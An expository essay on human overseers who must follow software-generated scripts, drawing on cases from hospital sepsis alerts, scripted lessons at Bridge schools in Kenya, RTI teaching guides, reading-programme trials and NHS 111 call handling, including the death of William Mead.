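# Human overseers who must follow machine-generated scripts

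## What a scripted overseer is, and what oversight needs

Human oversight of automation means that people watch what a system does and step in when it goes wrong. Companies and lawmakers rely on it heavily as a safeguard, especially for AI systems. But many overseers must follow instructions that software generates and their employers enforce, which limits how much they can correct.

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure an alert was wrong when it flagged one of her patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She believed the algorithm took no account of the patient's leukaemia. *Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, gives her account of the rules. She had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and she could face discipline if she overrode the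 alert and turned out to be wrong. "I can't know why," she said of such alerts. "I just have to do it." She drew the patient's blood, at some risk of infecting him, and the test came back negative.

Beebe was following a *script*, a set of step-by-step instructions delivered by software for what a worker should say, do or decide. She was also an *overseer*, someone whose employer expects them to notice and correct the errors of an automated process. A scripted overseer is in both positions. Beebe wanted to make an *override*, a person's decision to replace or refuse a system's instruction, but she lacked *discretion*, the freedom to decide a case on her own judgment.

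A script is *binding* if the worker may not depart from it, or is penalized for doing so. It is *advisory* if the worker may ignore or change it without penalty. By Beebe's account the script she faced was binding, but by her employer's it was advisory. UC Davis told the Journal that it recommends blood tests after a sepsis alert but does not require them, and that nurses face no discipline for an override unless it is "blatantly against standards of care". Beebe acted on her own understanding of the rule, and that determined what happened to the patient. *Authority*, the power to override, has to exist in practice as well as in policy, and a nurse who expects punishment for using it has little of it, even if she is mistaken about the punishment.

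It is hard to know how common her situation is. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the US, surveyed 1,042 nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of those, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. These percentages come from about 250 people, surveyed by a union that campaigns on the issue. The union's later survey should be read even more cautiously, because sources differ on whom it describes. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* reports that 29% of nurses could not override AI software, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses call for pause on healthcare AI* limits the figure to facilities that score pain and wounds from images and sounds, a much narrower group.

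Beebe had one other option, *escalation*, which means passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise. Elsewhere, employers also measure *adherence*, or how closely a worker follows the script. They may give each worker a *quality score* based on how often checkers agree that the worker followed the rules.

### Where scripts come from

Scripts have four origins, and the origin affects how easily a worker can spot a mistake.

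- **Written:** head office composes the words and software delivers them, as when a teacher reads a lesson from a tablet.
- **Rule-based:** software computes the next step from fixed rules, such as a tree of questions for a call handler.
- **Predicted:** a statistical model estimates something, such as the risk of sepsis, and an instruction follows from the estimate.
- **Generated:** a language model composes the instruction afresh for each case, such as a suggested reply to a customer.

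In practice, a script can come partly from a machine and partly from an institution's rules. At a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, an AI system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis, and the charge nurse told Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, and it might end up in her lungs. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told him to do it anyway, he refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument stepped in and ordered dopamine instead. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) reports that the patient got a slow infusion of fluids. The model had only estimated a risk, and the hospital's written protocol turned that estimate into an order. The hospital would not discuss the case,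 but said that AI supports its staff's judgment and does not supersede it.

Many of the cases that bear on scripted oversight, from classrooms to cockpits, involve written or rule-based scripts rather than modern AI. They are still good evidence about overseers' authority, time and willingness to object, because those depend mostly on the employer. A manager can punish an overseer for overriding an instruction just as easily whether a committee or a neural network produced it.

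They are weaker evidence about whether people notice errors. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same inputs, so an experienced worker can learn where it fails. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that people who monitor AI often have to interpret probabilistic signals, which may drift over time or show up only across many cases. Generated output is also harder to check because it tends to look finished. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining confident in their judgment. So if workers with little authority or time leave plain errors in a written script uncorrected,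 overseers of a language model in the same position will probably do no better and may well do worse.

### Authority, time and training

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The overseer must have *causal power*, meaning an available action that would make a real difference, and *epistemic access*, meaning enough knowledge to see the risk and know what would reduce it. The overseer must also have *self-control*, the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which a bored or exhausted person may lack, and *fitting intentions*, meaning they want to reduce the risk. An employer can most directly affect these conditions by granting or withholding authority, time and training.

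An overseer may have no authority. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The case appears in *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor that lists common wrong assumptions about oversight. Authority can also exist in name only. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no relevant difference a "pseudo-option", and their examples include a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. More often, perhaps, overseers can change the outcome but are discouraged from doing so. An overseer who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output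 stand because they lack a good explanation for rejecting it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts authority as real only if overrides do not harm the overseer's career where the employer measures throughput.

Overseers have too little time when their employer sets a pace that allows only a click. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing earlier reporting, describes military officers who approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic of the target and did not examine why the system had picked it. The time an overseer needs depends on the question. According to the European Union briefing, a person can quickly confirm that a photograph shows somebody driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is committing an offence.

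Training fails when it covers how to operate the system but not how the system goes wrong. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed them uncritically. Sterz and colleagues say that practice on known errors helps people find such errors later. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a limit to such training in 1983. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine.

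### Why the conditions multiply

Suppose a system issues a wrong instruction. For a person to correct it, four things have to happen, and the share of errors corrected is the product of their chances:

*share corrected = chance of having time to look × chance of recognising the error × chance of being allowed to act × chance of being willing to act*

Each chance applies only to errors that passed the previous step, so the chance of recognition is the chance that someone who had time to look recognizes the error. Sterz and colleagues don't give this formula, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, but multiplying the chances is a natural way to express their claim that every condition is necessary.

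In a hypothetical example, a system issues 1,000 wrong instructions. The overseer has time to look at 600 of them (60%), recognises 300 of those as errors (50%), is allowed to act on 30 of those (10%), and is willing to act on 24 of those (80%). The overseer therefore corrects 2.4% of the errors.

| Change to the invented example | Errors corrected per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No change | 24 |
| Always willing to act | 30 |
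| Always has time to look | 40 |
| Recognises every error | 48 |
| All of these improvements together | 100 |
| Allowed to act on 80% of recognised errors, nothing else changed | 192 |

In this example, perfect training lets the overseer correct 24 more cases out of 1,000. With authority at 10%, even an overseer with unlimited time, perfect recognition and complete willingness corrects only 10% of errors, because the product can't exceed its smallest factor. An employer therefore gains little from paying for courses and better screens without raising authority. Even in a decent workplace, with every factor at 80%, an overseer corrects only about 41% of errors.

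The model leaves out at least two things. The first is that people sometimes wrongly override good instructions, so a script that is nearly always right may produce better results than a person with full authority. The second is that the four chances affect each other. For example, someone whose objections never change the outcome has little reason to keep looking for errors.

### Deference by habit and under orders

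*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information against it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

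*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measures errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. The suggestions were simulated, so these are not error rates for a working clinic, but the effect was large, and experience only reduced it. The review calls it plausible that fluent language models could make the bias stronger, but found no study that tested this directly.

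Those radiologists were free to disagree with the screen, but it swayed their judgment. Beebe thought the blood test was pointless and complied because she believed she had to. In terms of the model, habit lowers the chance of recognising an error, while orders lower the chance of being allowed to act. Practice with faulty outputs might therefore have helped the radiologists, but it would only have made Beebe more certain of her view. An auditor who looked only at override records would see hardly any overrides in either case.

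People who are ordered to follow a machine can also come to do so out of habit. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Other clinicians warned that nurses who are penalized for overriding the AI will come to rely on it more.

### Who takes the blame

If overseers correct so few errors, it matters who is held responsible for the rest. Madeleine Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that responsibility often falls on the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

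One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. This override made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and nothing there showed that a crucial valve had been left closed two days earlier. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators contributed, but she objects that public blame fell on them and mostly missed the designers, managers and regulators who had created the conditions in which they worked.

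Scripted workers are easy to put in this position because their names are on the decisions. This is one reason that, as Euronews reports, National Nurses United wants nurses to be protected from discipline when they disregard automated advice.

Overseers themselves may not feel to blame. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system let them select from six, four, two or only one of the possible actions, depending on their group. As expected, people with one selectable action chose more accurately than everyone else, because the AI never removed the right answer in the nine scored rounds. They also felt less responsible when the drone crashed in the tenth. They could still reject every action, but across all groups people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. People with two selectable actions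 felt about as responsible as those with six, but were no more accurate.

### How far the comparison goes

An overseer of an AI system is there to check the system, whereas a teacher who reads a lesson from a screen is mostly there to teach, and a call handler is mostly there to handle the call. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a *task layer*, where people do the work with the system, from an *oversight layer*, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. The layers describe roles, and one person can hold both within the same minute, as when a radiologist uses a diagnostic tool and also corrects its errors.

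The comparison with scripted work is closest for people in that double role, which the phrase "human in the loop" tends to obscure. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that the phrase covers both systems in which the AI drives the process and people may intervene, and systems in which people decide and the AI assists. The comparison is looser for someone whose only job is to check, and adherence in particular means something different. A call handler who follows every instruction may be doing the job exactly as the employer intended, but an overseer who approves every AI output may have an excellent system or may have stopped checking, and the employer cannot tell which from the approval rate alone.

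## Schools where teachers read lessons from a screen

Teachers who read lessons from a screen also have a small oversight job. The lesson's writers cannot see the class, so the teacher has to notice when the children don't understand or an answer on the screen is wrong. A school that scripts its lessons has to decide how far teachers may act on what they notice. Some of the best evidence on that choice comes from a chain of private schools in Kenya.

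### Scripts for teachers and scripts for heads

Bridge International Academies, founded in 2009, grew to 405 schools in Kenya with more than 100,000 pupils, about 1% of the country's primary enrolment. It charged less than $100 a year. Its co-founder Jay Kimmelman took McDonald's as a model and said the company had to "standardize everything". *Can Education be Standardized?* (Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues, 2022) describes how standardization worked in Bridge's classrooms.

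Bridge gives each teacher a tablet computer that displays a guide to the lesson. The teacher reads the bold text aloud. The plain text gives instructions, some of which are shorthand for routines taught in training. For example, "scan" means walking around the whole room and looking at what each pupil is doing, and "signal" means making a particular gesture. Other cues mark when to erase the blackboard, praise pupils or tell them to close their books. To reward a good answer, the teacher can lead the class in one of several cheers with set words and movements.

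School heads also follow scripts. Twice a day they look in on teachers and record whether each one is actively leading the class and is on the correct lesson, and whether the pupils have the right materials. If something is wrong, the head follows further instructions on how to help. Once a day the head also observes a full lesson in six steps: prepare, observe, give feedback, follow up, give follow-up feedback and enter scores. The scores cover how well the teacher motivates pupils, follows the guide, checks pupils' work and responds to it. Teachers check in and out of each lesson on their tablets, and the classrooms have a long open window so that someone outside can see whether anyone is teaching.

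The head teacher is the closest thing to an overseer in the school, but supervises the teacher rather than the guide. Head office checks the guide by testing pupils up to seven times a year in each subject, and uses the results to revise the lessons. This is a sensible way to find a lesson that fails in hundreds of schools, but it does little for one class that can't follow the lesson on a particular morning.

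This arrangement let Bridge hire people whom a public school could not. New teachers got ten days of training, including quizzes, mock lessons and a written test. In 2017, 23% of Bridge's primary teachers had held a teaching certificate when they were hired, and the rest had no qualification beyond secondary school. The share among new hires rose to 57% by 2019, after a change in government rules. Bridge relied on a small central staff for expertise and had them write the procedures. Some of these staff were based in the United States and earned many times a teacher's salary.

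### The scholarship lottery

The World Bank's *Kenya* (2017), a brief on the research, lists critics' complaints that Bridge's teachers were underqualified, the schools ignored the national curriculum, staff turnover was high and the model wasn't cost-effective. Other critics worried that such rigid lessons would harm children's creativity.

A scholarship programme made it possible to test some of this. The charity United We Reach offered 10,000 two-year scholarships to Bridge schools, starting in January 2016. More than 25,000 eligible children applied, and a lottery chose the winners, so later differences between winners and losers probably came from the scholarship rather than from the kind of family that applies.

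Plenty of winners never enrolled at Bridge, and some losers enrolled anyway. Winning raised a child's chance of enrolling by about a third, so a simple comparison of winners with losers understates whatever the schools did. Gray-Lobe and colleagues corrected for this by dividing:

*effect of enrolling = effect of winning on scores ÷ effect of winning on enrolment*

If winners as a group finish about 0.27 standard deviations ahead, for instance, dividing by one-third gives an effect of 0.81 for the children who enrolled because they won. The method assumes that a scholarship changes scores only by getting children into Bridge. This might be false, because a scholarship also leaves some families with more money to spend on education. But winners' families did not spend more on tutoring, and score gains were larger in groups of pupils where enrolment rose more, and had little relation to changes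 in family spending.

After two years, survey staff visited the children at home and gave them tests based on the national curriculum. Among primary pupils who would probably have gone to a public school otherwise, enrolling at Bridge raised scores by 0.81 standard deviations. That is enough to move an average fourth-grader above roughly 79% of the grade, and equals about 0.89 of an extra year of schooling. Pre-primary children gained 1.35 standard deviations, or nearly a year and a half of extra schooling. These effects are larger than 99% of those in the large education studies that an earlier review had collected.

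Rote learning does not seem to explain the test gains of Bridge scholarship recipients. The gains still appeared when Gray-Lobe and colleagues left out questions that pupils could answer from memory. A test of divergent thinking, meant to measure creativity, showed no statistically significant difference between the recipients and other pupils. This result does not support the fear of a large loss of creativity, though it can't rule out a small one.

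Bridge pupils gained about as much under teachers with less than three years' experience or weak subject knowledge as under other Bridge teachers. Elsewhere, teachers' experience and subject knowledge help predict how much pupils learn. The script may have brought beginners close to the level of experienced colleagues, much as support software in customer-service centres helps novices most. Weaker pupils also gained more than stronger ones, so scores at Bridge ended up less spread out.

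The evaluation's ties to Bridge are a reason for some caution. The Gates Foundation and the Omidyar Network's education initiative helped fund it, and Bill Gates and the Omidyar Network had invested in Bridge. A Bridge co-founder also sat on the charity's board. The researchers took no payment from Bridge, though some were doing other research with it, and they wrote their analysis plan while partly blind to the data. It would be hard to produce effects this large from a lottery by choosing a favourable analysis.

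### Why the script may not deserve the credit

The lottery shows how children fared at Bridge schools but not which part of Bridge helped them, because the schools differed from public schools in many ways and the children experienced all of those differences at once.

| | Bridge | Public schools |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils per teacher, primary | 20 | 34 |
| Pupils per teacher, pre-primary | 13 | 31 |
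| Average monthly cost of a primary teacher | $116 | $563 |
| School day | Longer, with more Saturday classes | Shorter |
| Control over lessons | Step-by-step guide and daily checks | National curriculum |

Having a teacher in every classroom for the full day could by itself explain a good deal of the gain in scores, whatever the tablet displayed. Earlier surveys in Kenya found teachers absent from class on 47% of unannounced visits and teaching for about two hours and twenty minutes a day. Bridge schools had lower reported absence and more reported teaching time, and they could dismiss teachers far more easily than public schools can.

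Class size seems a weaker explanation, since Gray-Lobe and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied with the number of pupils per teacher at Bridge. Other private schools would be a better comparison than public ones, because they paid teachers about the same as Bridge did and had even smaller primary classes, at 17 pupils per teacher, but the lottery included too few children bound for those schools. In the researchers' preferred estimate, Bridge is as far ahead of other private primary schools as it is of public ones, but in an alternative estimate its lead over the other private schools is near zero.

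The script and the monitoring probably depended on each other. Head teachers can check lessons against a detailed guide, and teachers have a reason to use the guide if they know they will be checked. Measuring the separate effects would require randomly assigning schools to tablets alone, daily checks alone, both or neither, which the Kenyan lottery did not do.

The World Bank considers the standardized parts of Bridge's model promising enough to try in public schools, but warns that the evaluation supports no conclusion about private schools in general. Campaigners warned in GI-ESCR's *Civil society organisations highlight limitations of new study on Bridge International Academies* (2022) that people would use the results to justify for-profit schooling and scripted teaching. Bridge's parent company, NewGlobe, has cut its private schools in Kenya from 405 to 112 and now mostly sells its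 methods to governments, which set teachers' pay, qualifications and conditions. The Kenyan results therefore come from a version of the model that most of NewGlobe's pupils no longer experience.

### What the checks did not cover

The most serious allegations at Bridge were of child sexual abuse and had nothing to do with the lessons. In February 2020, staff from the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), the watchdog for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), visited Kenya about an unrelated complaint. The IFC, an arm of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, had put $13.5 million into Bridge's parent company. People in Nairobi told the CAO staff that they knew of 15 survivors of child sexual abuse by two Bridge teachers.

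CAO's *Second Compliance Monitoring Report* (2026) summarizes the investigation CAO published in October 2023, which found that the IFC had known of 23 incidents of child sexual abuse over the life of its investment. All but one took place while the IFC was supervising the project and should have been working with the company on measures to protect children. The CAO concluded that the IFC had breached its own sustainability policy. Four former pupils also complained that a teacher at a Bridge school had sexually abused and harassed them.

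The CAO was judging the investor and did not compare the rate of abuse at Bridge with the rate at other Kenyan schools, so its count doesn't show whether Bridge pupils were in more danger than other children. But Bridge monitored its teachers more closely than almost any other school. Heads looked in several times a day, tablets recorded the start and end of each lesson, and a passer-by could see into the room. Heads scored teachers on their teaching and on how closely they followed the guide, and a teacher could do well on every score while abusing a child. An investor or a parent who heard about the monitoring might easily have assumed it covered more than it did.

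In the pupil surveys from the Kenyan lottery, 83% of the comparison group reported that teachers used corporal punishment. Primary pupils who enrolled at Bridge were six percentage points less likely to report this, but eight points more likely to report hazards on their playing fields.

The IFC's leadership has acknowledged that the case shows the importance of protecting children when it supervises investments. In March 2024 its board approved a plan that included help for survivors, a review of its other investments and new training for staff. The CAO now rates parts of that plan as effective, including a guide to good practice on child safeguarding. By July 2026 the IFC had chosen two United Nations agencies to run a three-year support programme, but had not decided how survivors would get services or complain about them. It had been giving the four former pupils interim support since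 March 2025, but the CAO rated that support "Not Effective" after survivors complained of poor case management and too little guidance on getting economic help.

The US government's development finance agency had also invested in Bridge. According to *Kenya*, an account of the case by the advocacy group Inclusive Development International, the agency's accountability office confirmed the CAO's findings in March 2025. It found that the agency had known about the risk of abuse at Bridge and had failed to act.

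### When teachers change the lesson

Teachers departed from the guides quite often despite the monitoring. Gray-Lobe and colleagues cite a survey by Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, and the Kenya National Union of Teachers. About 52% of Bridge teachers said they always followed the guides, 14% said they did so most of the time, and 33% said "from time to time". Both organisations had campaigned against Bridge, and self-reports are often unreliable. Still, if the figures are roughly right, the large gains in Kenya came from schools where many teachers did not always follow the script.

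It is not known whether those departures helped or hurt lessons at Bridge, but RTI International, a research institute that runs literacy programmes for aid donors, studied the question elsewhere. In 2017 its researchers watched 27 lessons taught from printed guides in Ethiopia, Kenya, Malawi and Uganda. They recorded each change a teacher made, judged whether it improved the lesson, and then asked the teachers why they had made some of the changes.

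Overall, 59% of the changes made the lesson worse, 26% made it better and 16% made no difference. The numbers varied a lot by country:

| | Weighted changes per 30 minutes | Share that made the lesson worse |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 11 | 24% |
| Malawi | 13 | 50% |
| Ethiopia | 14 | 65% |
| Uganda | 24 | 74% |

(The weighting counts a skipped activity as three changes and a partly skipped one as two.)

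Teachers' additions to the lessons were usually harmless or useful. One Kenyan teacher went back over the letters "f" and "p" from the day before, and a teacher in Malawi brought in a bicycle to explain a word. The problem was that teachers tended to drop the part where pupils practised on their own or with a partner, which left children listening or repeating. When teachers skipped part of an activity, this made the lesson worse 99% of the time.

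Teachers made some of these changes by accident, so they were not overrides. A quarter of the Ugandan teachers had forgotten an activity. Their guide put instructions in one place and content in another, and the version for lessons in Luganda had its instructions in English. But the most common explanation for a change was the pupils' needs. One Ethiopian teacher left out reading, word study and writing for fear that the class would not understand. Some teachers also said they found it hard to teach an exercise in which children guess what a story will be about, because a child might guess wrong. They seem to have missed the purpose of the exercise, which is to get children thinking about the story before they read it.

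These teachers could change the lesson and wanted to help, but they often did not understand why it was designed the way it was, so they cut the parts that mattered. RTI's observers saw teachers spoil good instructions about twice as often as they improved on the guide, which suggests that giving overseers more freedom is not enough.

The finding comes from a tiny sample. RTI judged departures from guides it had helped develop, and it did not measure what pupils learned in those lessons. The projects also chose schools that were implementing the programme unusually well, so a typical classroom may look worse.

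### How much script is best

RTI also compared 34 printed guides from 19 of its projects in 13 countries. To measure how heavily each guide was scripted, its researchers gave up to 50 points for the number of pages per lesson and up to 50 for the number of words per page, in each case relative to the highest guide in the set:

*scripting index = 50 × (pages per lesson ÷ highest pages per lesson) + 50 × (words per page ÷ highest words per page)*

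A French guide from Haiti had the most pages per lesson, with 3,679 words over 11 pages. It scored 50 for pages and about 32 for words per page, for a total of 82.4. An Indonesian guide with 154 words per lesson scored 19.5. The average score was 40.2.

On average, programmes that used guides raised children's reading speed by 6.1 correct words per minute, which RTI equates to nearly half a year of schooling. But the more heavily scripted programmes did worse, with gains 1.4 words per minute smaller for each additional 10 points on the index. Taken literally, that implies a gap of almost nine words per minute between the Haitian and Indonesian guides, which is more than the average gain.

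RTI does not claim that the relationship between scripting and results is causal, and it was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. Scripting accounted for 12% of the variation in results. Newer programmes tended to have shorter guides, but they also benefited from years of experience in running such programmes. In Kenya, an early programme's English guide for first grade had 1,549 words per lesson, while the guide for its national successor, Tusome, had 307. Tusome produced far larger gains, but the two programmes differed in more than the length of their guides.

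The index also measures length, which is different from how binding a script is, since a long guide may go unused and a head teacher may strictly enforce a one-page guide. The Kenyan teachers whom RTI observed had one of the least scripted of the recent guides, yet they followed it more closely than the teachers in the other countries did, and most of the changes they made were good. A short guide is easier to follow and understand, and a teacher who understands a lesson can more easily improve it. Some of the teachers with longer guides struggled just to read all the words aloud.

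RTI advises starting the year with fully scripted lessons and moving to a lighter plan once teachers know the routine. Guides designed this way tended to be associated with better results. A Kenyan teacher said in an interview that the full script was meant to let teachers get used to it before moving on to the short one.

### Following the script first, then changing it

A randomised trial in North Carolina provides firmer evidence for that order. Kim, Burkhauser and colleagues studied READS, a programme meant to keep children reading over the summer holidays, in *Effectiveness of Structured Teacher Adaptations to an Evidence-Based Summer Literacy Program*. At the end of the school year, teachers give six scripted lessons on a routine for understanding a book. An algorithm matches each child to suitable books, which arrive by post over the summer, and the programme sends families reminders.

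The trial involved 27 elementary schools with high poverty rates and 125 fourth-grade teachers. All of the schools had used the standard version the year before. Kim and colleagues grouped similar schools into pairs and one trio, then randomly chose one school from each group to adapt the programme while the others repeated it as written. Teachers in the adapting schools worked in teams with colleagues from the same grade, set a practical goal and used information about their own pupils to extend or modify parts of the programme. The researchers call this *structured adaptation*.

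In the autumn, pupils in schools where teachers could adapt the programme scored 0.12 standard deviations higher in reading comprehension than pupils in schools that had repeated the script, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The gain is modest, but the scripted programme itself had raised scores by an average of only 0.06 standard deviations in earlier experiments. The teachers who could adapt still taught the core of the programme faithfully, and most of their changes aimed to get families and children more involved with the books. About a fifth of the pupils dropped out of the study before the final test, at similar rates in both groups.

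*Scaffolding fidelity and adaptation in educational program implementation* (Quinn and Kim, 2017) reports a randomised trial of a reading programme in which the better approach seems to have depended on whether teachers had used the programme the previous year. Teachers new to it learned and taught better when the emphasis was on following it closely, while those who had used it before did better with structured adaptation. Pupils benefited more from adaptation only if their teacher already had experience with the scripted version.

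The right amount of discretion may change as a person learns the job. A trial that mixed new and experienced teachers could find that discretion had no average benefit, even if it helped the experienced teachers and hurt the new ones.

Kim and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison in a peer-tutoring programme, where researchers marked some activities as core, which teachers could not change, and left the others open. Every teacher had used the programme before. Pupils whose teachers customised the open activities scored between 0.25 and 0.60 standard deviations higher than pupils whose teachers followed the script as written. However, the teachers were not randomly assigned, and those who customised may have been better teachers to begin with. Making only some parts of a script binding is more practical than applying a single rule to all of it.

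*Asset-Based Implementation of Structured Adaptations in an Online Third-Grade Content Literacy Intervention*, by Relyea, Gilbert and colleagues, describes a later preregistered trial of structured adaptation with 95 teachers and 1,914 pupils in 26 schools. The trial also found a benefit, though a smaller one, of about 0.07 for science reading comprehension. The paper adds that teachers adapt programmes whether or not anyone intends them to. Teachers in a school that forbids all changes may therefore make them anyway, but without the preparation that made them useful in North Carolina.

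### When the slide itself is wrong

These trials tested programmes that researchers had already refined, and most of the changes at issue concerned teaching method. Factual errors on the screen are a different problem. In Houston, Texas, teachers in the school district's New Education System work through centrally written slides with set timings, while observers visit their classrooms. Reports have described both errors and AI-generated passages in the materials, but they don't establish how common the errors are.

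Bridge can revise a faulty guide once and remove the fault from every school. A newly generated passage has not been used before, and the teacher may be the first person to read it with a class in mind. Correcting a wrong fact is also much safer than most of the changes that RTI's observers marked down. A teacher can see that a date is wrong without understanding the theory behind the lesson, and fixing it does not reduce the pupils' practice. A district could require teachers to follow a lesson's structure and still let any of them correct its facts.

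Written permission to correct slides would not be enough on its own. A teacher who stops to explain that a slide is wrong falls behind the timer, perhaps with an observer in the room. If the observer marks the teacher down for the lost minutes, the slide is in practice mandatory despite the policy, and the teacher's safest choice is to read out the error and move on.

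## Health phone lines where call handlers follow software

On a medical phone line, a fault in the script or in how someone uses it can delay an ambulance. The person reading out the questions usually has no clinical training. England runs its urgent-care line, NHS 111, this way. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026) reports that the line gets 20.6 million calls a year and that nearly 18% of them end before the caller reaches anyone.

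Most calls are answered by *health advisors*, the NHS's term for call handlers who are not clinicians. They use a program called NHS Pathways, which shows them what to say next, like the software in commercial call centres. In a letter to the Sunderland coroner, NHS England (2026) writes that all 111 services and more than half of England's 999 emergency lines use it. The handler who assesses the caller with the program is often also the only person who could notice that its outcome is wrong.

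### How a call runs

NHS Pathways assesses callers without diagnosing them. Its questions cover the most dangerous possibilities first, and the assessment ends at the first serious one that the answers can't rule out. The point where it ends determines the outcome, or *disposition*, which ranges from an emergency ambulance to self-care.

In a letter to the Surrey coroner, NHS England (2026) describes the order of questions. In "Module 0" the handler checks for immediate threats to life, such as loss of consciousness. In "Module 1" the handler picks the caller's main problem with the help of on-screen notes. That choice opens a pathway, which is a set of questions about a problem such as vomiting or headache. The software computes the outcome from the answers.

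Writing to another coroner about a severe bleed, NHS England (2026) gives a worked example. An adult's call could go like this:

1. Is there any bleeding, or has there been, even if it has stopped?
2. Has it been heavy in the last two hours? The notes suggest signs such as a puddle or a soaked towel.
3. How much blood is there? "2 mugfuls or more" leads to the next question.
4. Is it coming from a wound, and is it spraying or spurting out? A "yes" produces a Category 2 ambulance, the second most urgent kind, for major blood loss.

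These scripted questions ask callers what they can see, which NHS England prefers to asking them to judge whether a bleed is out of control. This lets a caller and a call handler who both lack medical knowledge reach a sensible outcome, but a symptom affects that outcome only if someone has written a question about it.

### What a handler may decide

Handlers choose the pathway and decide which answer best fits the caller's words. They should also *probe* (ask follow-up questions until an answer is clear). But instructors tell them not to deviate from the scripted questions, according to NHS England's *Root Cause Analysis Investigation Report* (2016), a review of a child's death. Clinicians on the line, however, can diverge from the algorithm and recommend something more appropriate, according to *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues,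 2025).

A handler who has doubts is supposed to escalate the call, and the rules allow this in many situations. NHS England expects handlers to bring in a clinician when medication or medical terms complicate the call, when information is ambiguous, after three "not sure" answers, or when they reach the limits of their knowledge. They can also make an "early exit", which transfers the call to a clinician. The training motto is "If in doubt, shout." Under the software licence, every provider must have clinicians available around the clock.

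The licence specifies ten weeks of training, which includes coursework and supervised practice, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. Practice Plus Group (2025), which runs 111 services, advertises a six-week course with two written tests and role-played calls. Call handlers must complete more training with each new version of the software, about every 12 weeks.

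Providers audit handlers' calls every month, checking skills that include how well they probe. Inexperienced handlers and those who fall below minimum standards are audited more often, according to NHS England Digital's *Training and continuous quality improvement (CQI)*. Managers can also see each handler's call lengths and rate of transfers to clinicians. NHS England Digital doesn't say whether a high transfer rate counts against handlers, but one who suspects it does has a reason to transfer fewer calls.

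### The death of William Mead

William Mead was a year old and had had a cough for weeks when his mother, Melissa, rang 111 on Saturday 13 December 2014. He was vomiting, and a GP had seen him the previous afternoon, when his temperature was 40°C. The call lasted 14 minutes. The handler chose the vomiting pathway, but some of Melissa Mead's answers did not fit a yes or no.

| Question | Her answer | What the handler did |
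|---|---|---|
| Is he fighting for every breath? | No, but his breathing was slightly more laboured | Did not probe enough |
| Is he limp or floppy? | Not floppy, but limp: if you picked up his arm, it flopped down | Did not probe |
| Has he been crying for more than an hour? | For 45 minutes, but he was calmer now | Chose "no" |

She also said that William was staring into space, which the handler did not ask about further, and that his temperature was down after a day and a half of fever. A sharp fall in temperature can be a warning sign of sepsis, but the software was not sensitive to such a fall. Its fever question was about fevers lasting three days or more.

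The outcome was a consultation within six hours. An out-of-hours GP rang at 6.52 pm, when William was asleep. The GP offered a clinic visit, but when Melissa Mead asked for his professional opinion, he advised letting William sleep. The next morning she found William not breathing. He had died of septicaemia, with pneumonia and an abscess in his lung.

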